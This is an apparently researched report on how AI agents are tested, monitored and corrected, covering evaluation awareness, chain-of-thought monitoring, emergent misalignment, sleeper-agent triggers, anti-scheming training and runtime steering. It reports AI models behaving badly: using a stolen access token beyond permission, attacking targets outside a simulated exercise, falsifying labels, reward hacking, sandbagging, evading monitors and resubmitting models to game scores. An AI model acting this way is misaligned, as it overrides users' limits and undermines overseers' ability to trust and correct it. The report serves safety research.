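The model could identify nearly every test when asked, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. It mentioned being tested far less often when not asked. Since a model may recognise a test without writing that down, a search of its reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests. The 5.4% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

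There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. The share of runs in which the model expressed awareness fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If the summary is accurate, the model had shown no misaligned behaviour partly because it knew it was being tested.

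Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in September, includes tests by Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one of these tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model recognised tests so often and the testing period was so short.

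Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. AISI doesn't find this very reassuring, because in real incidents other developers' models have wrongly declared their surroundings simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

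### Tests built from real traffic

One way to avoid evaluation awareness is to build tests from real work. OpenAI does this by taking old conversations and having a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The same automated grader counted each kind in simulated replies before release and in real ones afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases in 100,000 might correspond to a true rate of 10. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the forecasts got the direction right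 far more often than OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts and were right in 7 of 13 cases, little better than chance.

But for GPT-5.4, a preregistered statistical test by Williams and colleagues showed no overall advantage for the method over assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer to the truth for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these cases, but nobody can identify them before release.

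The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, and calculate that without those differences the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They believe they have since removed the main difference. The method's best result in finding a new behaviour also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Searching simulated replies would have revealed it before release, but Williams and colleagues established this only in retrospect, and only for this one fairly common behaviour.

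Those forecasts mostly concern chatbot replies, because the data excluded Codex and business customers. Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely repeat a database migration on the live database, and an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools, with access to the code as it stood at the time, a library of past tool responses and read-only connections to some services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. They gave a judge model pairs of trajectories, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

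OpenAI then used the method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. It counted severe cases, meaning behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 such flags and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although it received fewer in total.

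Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. So these mentions don't explain the improvement, though Astra might have recognized other tests without saying so, which could explain part of it.

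Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these older conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time. The method cannot measure rare failures with either source. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial testing for such behaviour.

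### Written reasoning as a warning sign

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal things that an action does not. The deletion command alone would have looked routine, but if the retailer's agent had written, "These may be live orders, but asking would take too long", a monitor could have caught the problem before the deletion.

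To test how much a model's written reasoning helps with monitoring, OpenAI gives a monitor only the reasoning, only the actions, or both, and asks it questions about what the model did. Monitors that read the reasoning generally do much better than those that see only actions, and they do better still when the reasoning is long. Reasoning is especially useful for separating honest mistakes from deliberate ones, because an agent that does poor work on purpose may take the same actions as one that lacks the skill.

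This warning sign works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI studied how well models could control the form and content of their reasoning on request, and judged that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI found a similar increase. A monitor also has less to read when a model can do more without writing anything down. AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems without writing any reasoning at a level equivalent to about 31 minutes of work, up from under 4 minutes for Sol, though it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the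 problems in training.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out or plays down the evidence a monitor needs. The gap between Astra and Sol narrowed when both wrote at length. A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of that difference came from quirks of the tests. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's own monitors do, did worse on Astra at most output lengths.

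How much this matters in practice depends on the misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to do badly on a test and hide it. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In one test, however, Astra's reasoning became less revealing when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read that reasoning, without telling it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also stresses that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol, and that it found no sign of Astra concealing complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

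The decline also affects the comparison on internal coding tasks, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour there by judging the models' reasoning. The monitor flagged 34 severe cases in Astra's work and 73 in Sol's. If it was a little less than half as likely to catch a severe case in Astra's work as in Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. So large a drop seems unlikely, because severe cases tend to show in the actions themselves. Even a smaller drop would mean that Astra improved less than the flags suggest.

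Nobody has yet established why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI reports that this control grew during training and is fairly confident that the model's architecture, known as a looped Transformer, did not cause it. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' concern about the architecture. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In remarks that The Stack reproduces, Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, called himself deeply worried and wrote that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now".

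OpenAI nevertheless extended this kind of monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

### Failures that nobody has labelled

Every miss rate above is a share of known failures, which can be misleading. In its study with paid testers, Anthropic planted the dangerous commands and so knew about all of them. The classifier let through 6 of the 143 commands that testers had stopped (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they had approved (12%). If Anthropic had known only about the commands that testers stopped, it would have put the classifier's miss rate at 4% instead of the true 11%.

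Similarly, the 52 real overeager actions are in Anthropic's test set because an employee refused them or somebody flagged them later. The 17% miss rate may therefore understate the miss rate in real work. The size of the gap depends partly on how many overeager actions employees approved and nobody later flagged. Suppose there were 48 of these, making 100 in all. The true miss rate would be 9% if the classifier caught all 48 and 57% if it caught none.

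Tests built from real traffic have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues used the same grader to forecast misbehaviour and to check for it after release, so any kind the grader missed would be absent from both counts, and the forecast would look accurate. They also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, but such a search would miss any kind it could not recognise.

People can find common failures by reading a random sample of the actions that a monitor let through, but they are likely to miss rare ones. If ten of a million actions are harmful and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, about two would get past it. Someone who spent 330 hours checking 10,000 of the unflagged actions would have about a 2% chance of finding either one.

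## Controlled tests of correction

When a developer retrains a model until a failure caught by a monitor no longer appears, the failure may be gone, or it may now appear only in situations the developer didn't test. Experiments are a good way to distinguish these outcomes, because researchers can cause a failure themselves, repair it, and then look for it where they have reason to expect it. However, a fault that researchers introduce with a short training run may be easier to remove than one that developed over months of ordinary training.

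### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow cause

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answers ordinary programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Such a failure is hard to diagnose because someone who sees the medical advice has no obvious reason to suspect the programming examples.

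In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the training data is more likely to overlook subtle errors.

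Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They found a feature (a pattern of activity they could measure and adjust) that normally responds to text by morally dubious characters. They suggest that a model learns many such characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples strengthen a malicious one, including its other behaviours. Turning the feature down reduced the misalignment. The feature may also give early warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such features in four models with public weights, and brought misaligned models' rates of misalignment almost back to normal by adjusting single features.

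The damage was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated examples seem to have done more to stop misalignment spreading beyond code than to remove the original habit. The researchers caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment, which was easy to provoke and easy for an automated grader to recognise.

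### Repairs that depend on the context

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair on a larger scale. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On the standard questions, the share of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1%. When they added an instruction to the same questions to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code, the share rose to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

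In this experiment, the remaining problem was small. It was much larger when the training data mixed good and bad examples from the start, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a large training set.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
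| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misbehaviour went well beyond bad recipes. In general, the right cue brings back the same wide range of harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception as in the original experiments.

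Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the bad training examples an instruction that makes the behaviour in them appropriate. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave only when it receives that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction reduced misalignment in ordinary use, but telling the model that it was a direct, honest assistant brought some of the misalignment back. The same sentence had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the insecure code.

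One set of training examples made GPT-4.1 give its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in a particular format. When an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters was added during training, most of the resulting models almost never gave that name without the prompt, but did so close to 100% of the time with it. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, so the individual percentages matter less than how hard the triggers are to guess. A developer who knows which examples were bad can build tests that resemble them, but one who doesn't has far too many possible cues to try.

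In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger can also arise by accident.

The researchers used small amounts of fine-tuning, but developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. Two features of that process appear to reduce misalignment. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning. Most of that second reduction remained when the researchers removed the reasoning from the examples, and they do not fully explain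 why.

### When a repair in chat doesn't reach the agent

A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found a more worrying gap in a setting close to how companies train their products. The models had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned in other ways as a result. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, guided by human preferences between answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On tests in which the model worked as an agent, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, though this was the worst of the agent results and the training may typically have removed more. An agent retrained this way might still delete customer records without checking, even if it could explain why that is wrong.

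Inoculation prompting worked better in Anthropic's study than in the smaller experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why Anthropic's results were better. Its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Reward hacking may also be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. Anthropic also tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so its figures don't cover cases where a user's instructions resemble that prompt.

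How far reward hacking spreads may depend on the model and the training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It showed no misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which a developer who ran only that test would have missed.

Changing what a model reads about reward hacking does not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then underwent reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

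Deleting the harmful actions from an agent's training examples also failed in an experiment reported in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). The examples came from another model that had been instructed to misbehave. The researchers suspect that traces of that instruction remained in the harmless-looking parts of each trajectory, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the steps, but they didn't establish which. Cleaning up a bad batch of training data one action at a time is therefore risky, and discarding the batch may be safer.

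*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence that training can repair agents. The tasks let an agent gain by breaking a rule, but they also had an honest solution. Reinforcement learning made these violations common even when such tasks were a minority of the training set. Safety training in the same kind of environment then carried over to new tasks, new wording and different permissions, and the agent adjusted when someone gave it wider authority. This is close to what the retailer needs, but a program could check for every violation in these tasks, and no program at the retailer could have checked whether the finance department still needed the old orders.

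### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a fix for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Such actions are inherently hard to observe. OpenAI trained two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. Under these principles, the model must not take covert actions or strategically deceive, and it must report violations. If it cannot comply, it must refuse and alert a person.

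| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, 26 evaluations | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, 26 evaluations | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The roughly thirtyfold reduction is impressive because OpenAI measured it on tasks that were not used in training. Different researchers built the 26 evaluations independently, using different methods, and the evaluations covered more than 180 simulated environments. Some serious failures remained, though they were rare. Covert actions still occurred in 0.4% of trials, or one in 250.

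The training was much less effective in ordinary conversations, where it cut deception by only about half. These conversations resembled real use and included cases in which ChatGPT might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

Some of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested. If so, that part would disappear in real use. After the anti-scheming training, the models mentioned being evaluated more often. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. OpenAI does not say how much of the reduction this explains. Ordinary training for greater ability also made models more aware of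 tests, so leaving out the anti-scheming training would not have avoided the problem.

OpenAI says that training that punishes visible scheming may remove it or may teach the model to hide it, and that both outcomes produce the same clean test results. The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning to tell them apart. That evidence was available for o3 and o4-mini but is less dependable for GPT-6 Astra.

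### Automated repair of measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that developers can repair known failures. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the repair work and reduced all ten of the failures they targeted, including deception, reward hacking, prompt injection, power-seeking and sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees).

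For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with public weights. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and the other agents could build on the result.

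Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. On a scale from 0 to 1, a benchmark's closed fraction is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks (attempts to talk it into a forbidden answer) before training and 90% after, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and calculated the overall score as the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 50%. This discourages methods that fix only one version of a problem. They also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

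For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods helped with almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations of up to five turns. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

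In experiments on sycophancy that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed between 23% and 29% of the gap, so it mitigated sycophancy without eliminating it.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could submit an idea only once, without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence that repeated attempts help than that agents have better ideas than humans.

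In a test closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet produced a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet had been optimising for the same type of audit that produced the score, so the comparison probably overstates how well its method works.

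A monitor that read the agents' 1,601 trajectories afterwards found cheating in 39 of them. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the true number could be higher.

All of this depends on someone having identified the failure and found a way to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such a measure, and that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this danger. They acknowledge that failures that appear only after days of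 agent work would be much slower to study, because each attempted repair would need a long test. They also did not test whether their repairs still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Later training and side effects

Developers usually keep training a model after repairing it, to make it more useful. Earlier research found that this can undo safety training. Even harmless training examples can make a chatbot more willing to answer dangerous requests, and some studies found a similar loss of safety in agents that search the web.

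Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same result but got a different one. He used 144 tasks with simulated tools, mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one task, much like the retailer's problem, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible. The 19 public-weight models he tested generally acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

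Plaut trained four of these models to prefer safer trajectories, then trained them again to prefer more helpful ones, and tested them on tasks they had not seen. He measured how much of the safety gain persisted by comparing them with models trained only for helpfulness. On average, 84% of the gain remained. For example, if a model scored 1.0 for safety after helpfulness training alone and 2.0 after safety training alone, keeping 84% of the gain would mean scoring 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training.

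This is good news for repairs to agents, but the models were small, the tools were simulated, and the models went through only one later round of training, on the same type of task. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness, so later training changes it little. He also notes that the earlier studies mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from carrying out a legitimate request carefully.

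But Plaut found that safer models were less helpful across all the ways he combined the training, and differences in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once did not improve this trade-off. Some trajectories in the training data did score well on both counts. In these, the agent typically used its tools to gather information and then offered the user clear options. For the retailer, that would mean listing the tables that slow down the report and asking which records the company still needs. The models did not learn this strategy from the examples.

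A repair can also make a different failure worse. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when its input varies in unimportant ways. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in models researchers had deliberately made misaligned, this training suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment but amplified sycophancy. The paper attributes this to the method strengthening whatever behaviour is already stable, as sycophancy was in these models. It recommends repairing such failures before consistency training, and searching for new ones afterwards on a model of the size the developer intends to release.

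### Correction during a task

Developers can also correct an agent while it works, without changing the model. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, a system for agents that fix bugs in large software projects. Fixed rules check each step for ten signs of trouble, such as repeating the same action, spending too long in one phase or submitting a fix without testing it. When a rule detects a problem, the system gives the agent either standard advice or advice from a stronger language model on what to do next. It blocks the more serious mistakes before they take effect. After less serious ones, it lets the agent continue with the advice in view.

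In LivePlan, Liu and colleagues separated the decision to intervene from the advice because a language model asked to diagnose a problem tends to find one, even when the agent is doing well. They tested LivePlan on two collections of real bugs, SWE-bench Verified and the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

| Bugs | Agent's model | Solved without LivePlan | Solved with LivePlan | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
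|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 33 | 2 |
| Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 38 | 2 |
| Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Verified | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 49.4% | 56 | 12 |
| Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 48.4% | 68 | 7 |
| Verified | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2% | 79.2% | 28 | 7 |

The last two columns count only tasks in which LivePlan intervened. On the Pro bugs, it turned 92 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. A competing method, which analyzes a finished run and then writes the agent an entirely new plan, gained 63 successes and lost 60. Its plans were often specific but wrong, and the agents followed them. When LivePlan turned a success into a failure, it was usually because the agent didn't follow good advice. The strongest model gained least, so the benefit may be smaller for agents that already solve most of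 their tasks.

Liu and colleagues measured whether agents fixed bugs, but not whether they did damage while doing so. The retailer's agent didn't repeat the same steps or get stuck, so rules like LivePlan's probably would not have stopped it.

Intervening can also do much more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failing run and one successful run, it ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. On a set of research questions, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and at most 38.5% with them.

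The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a simulated household, one agent failed 89% of its tasks. A trial on 50 tasks suggested that intervention would rescue 12% of its failures and ruin 56% of its successes, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The agent was just bad enough to benefit, and on the full set of 202 tasks its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. For an agent with the same *r* and *d* that usually succeeds, the same help would be a disaster. A recovery rate alone, such as the 45% in Dubey's experiment with rewinding, therefore cannot tell an operator whether to intervene.

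Vasudev and colleagues' interventions were cruder than LivePlan's, since a bare warning alerts an agent to a problem without explaining how to fix it. They recommend testing such a system on about 50 tasks before switching it on. That can reveal a large drop in ordinary performance, but it is far too few tasks to measure protection against a rare disaster. The formula also counts every failure equally, whereas the retailer might gladly lose ten finished reports to save its order history.

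## Long-running and multi-agent experiments

In most of the tests described so far, one agent worked on one task, and the test ended when the agent finished. A deployed agent may run the same job every night for a year, keep notes from one week to the next and take messages from other agents. Some of the resulting failures can't appear in a short test. Researchers have measured how inconsistent many models are from run to run, but much of the evidence about behaviour over weeks comes from a few closely watched cases.

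### The same task five times

An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times each in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The models range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but do not include GPT-6 Astra. The tasks came from two benchmarks. In GAIA, an agent browses the web, handles files and combines what it finds. In τ-bench, it handles customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

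They adapted four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure across runs; the kinds of action taken; their order; the cost and time used |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
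| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success rate; confidence on successes and on failures; a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task when its five runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 when four succeed, and 0.04 when three do. Agents with the same success rate can therefore score differently. At a 60% success rate, an agent that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in three of five runs scores 0.04. Only the first agent's operator can learn which tasks not to give it. Because five runs are a small sample, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still score 0.2 on average.

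Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, since it gives full marks to a weak model that always fails a hard task and almost none to a better model that solves it half the time.

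Agents repeated the same kinds of action more consistently than the order of those actions. To compare order, the researchers counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. If one run goes "search, read, edit, test" and another goes "read, search, edit, test", they match 100% on kinds of action but only 50% on order. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new run will follow the same sequence as one she has already checked.

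Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the data format. Many handled reworded instructions less well, which is odd because rewording doesn't change the task. This matters in practice because customers phrase the same request differently.

The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. In recent models these ratings match the average success rate more closely, but they can do so without helping a reviewer decide which tasks to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its failures get the same rating as its successes. On GAIA, the models had not become noticeably better at giving lower ratings to their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A company that has people review only low-confidence work would miss many of these failures.

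Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the most severe. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks and an agent with the most severe violations in 1% would both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

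The overall score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The result covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the violations.

Inconsistency also makes incident replay a weaker test of a fix. If an agent fails a task one time in five, one successful replay after a fix is little evidence that the fix worked, because the unrepaired agent would have passed four times in five. Engineers would need 14 successful replays in a row to bring the chance that an unrepaired agent would pass them all below 5%.

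### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do each task, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty and does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

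GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks 137 minutes long and 80% of the time on tasks 25 minutes long, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. These lengths are its 50% and 80% horizons, and a user who wanted the higher success rate would have to choose tasks about 5.5 times shorter. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, so the 50% horizon grew by about 49% between the two models and the 80% horizon by 25%.

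Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer run. If so, reliability follows ability after a delay. The 5.5-fold gap between the two horizons is about two and a half doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the best models' 80% horizon matches a given model's 50% horizon about ten months later.

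For unattended work, 80% is still a low standard. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a rough idea. The method assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. Since a rise of 1.39 divides the task length by 5.5, a rise of 4.60 divides it by

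5.5^(4.60/1.39) ≈ 280

which leaves tasks of about half a minute.

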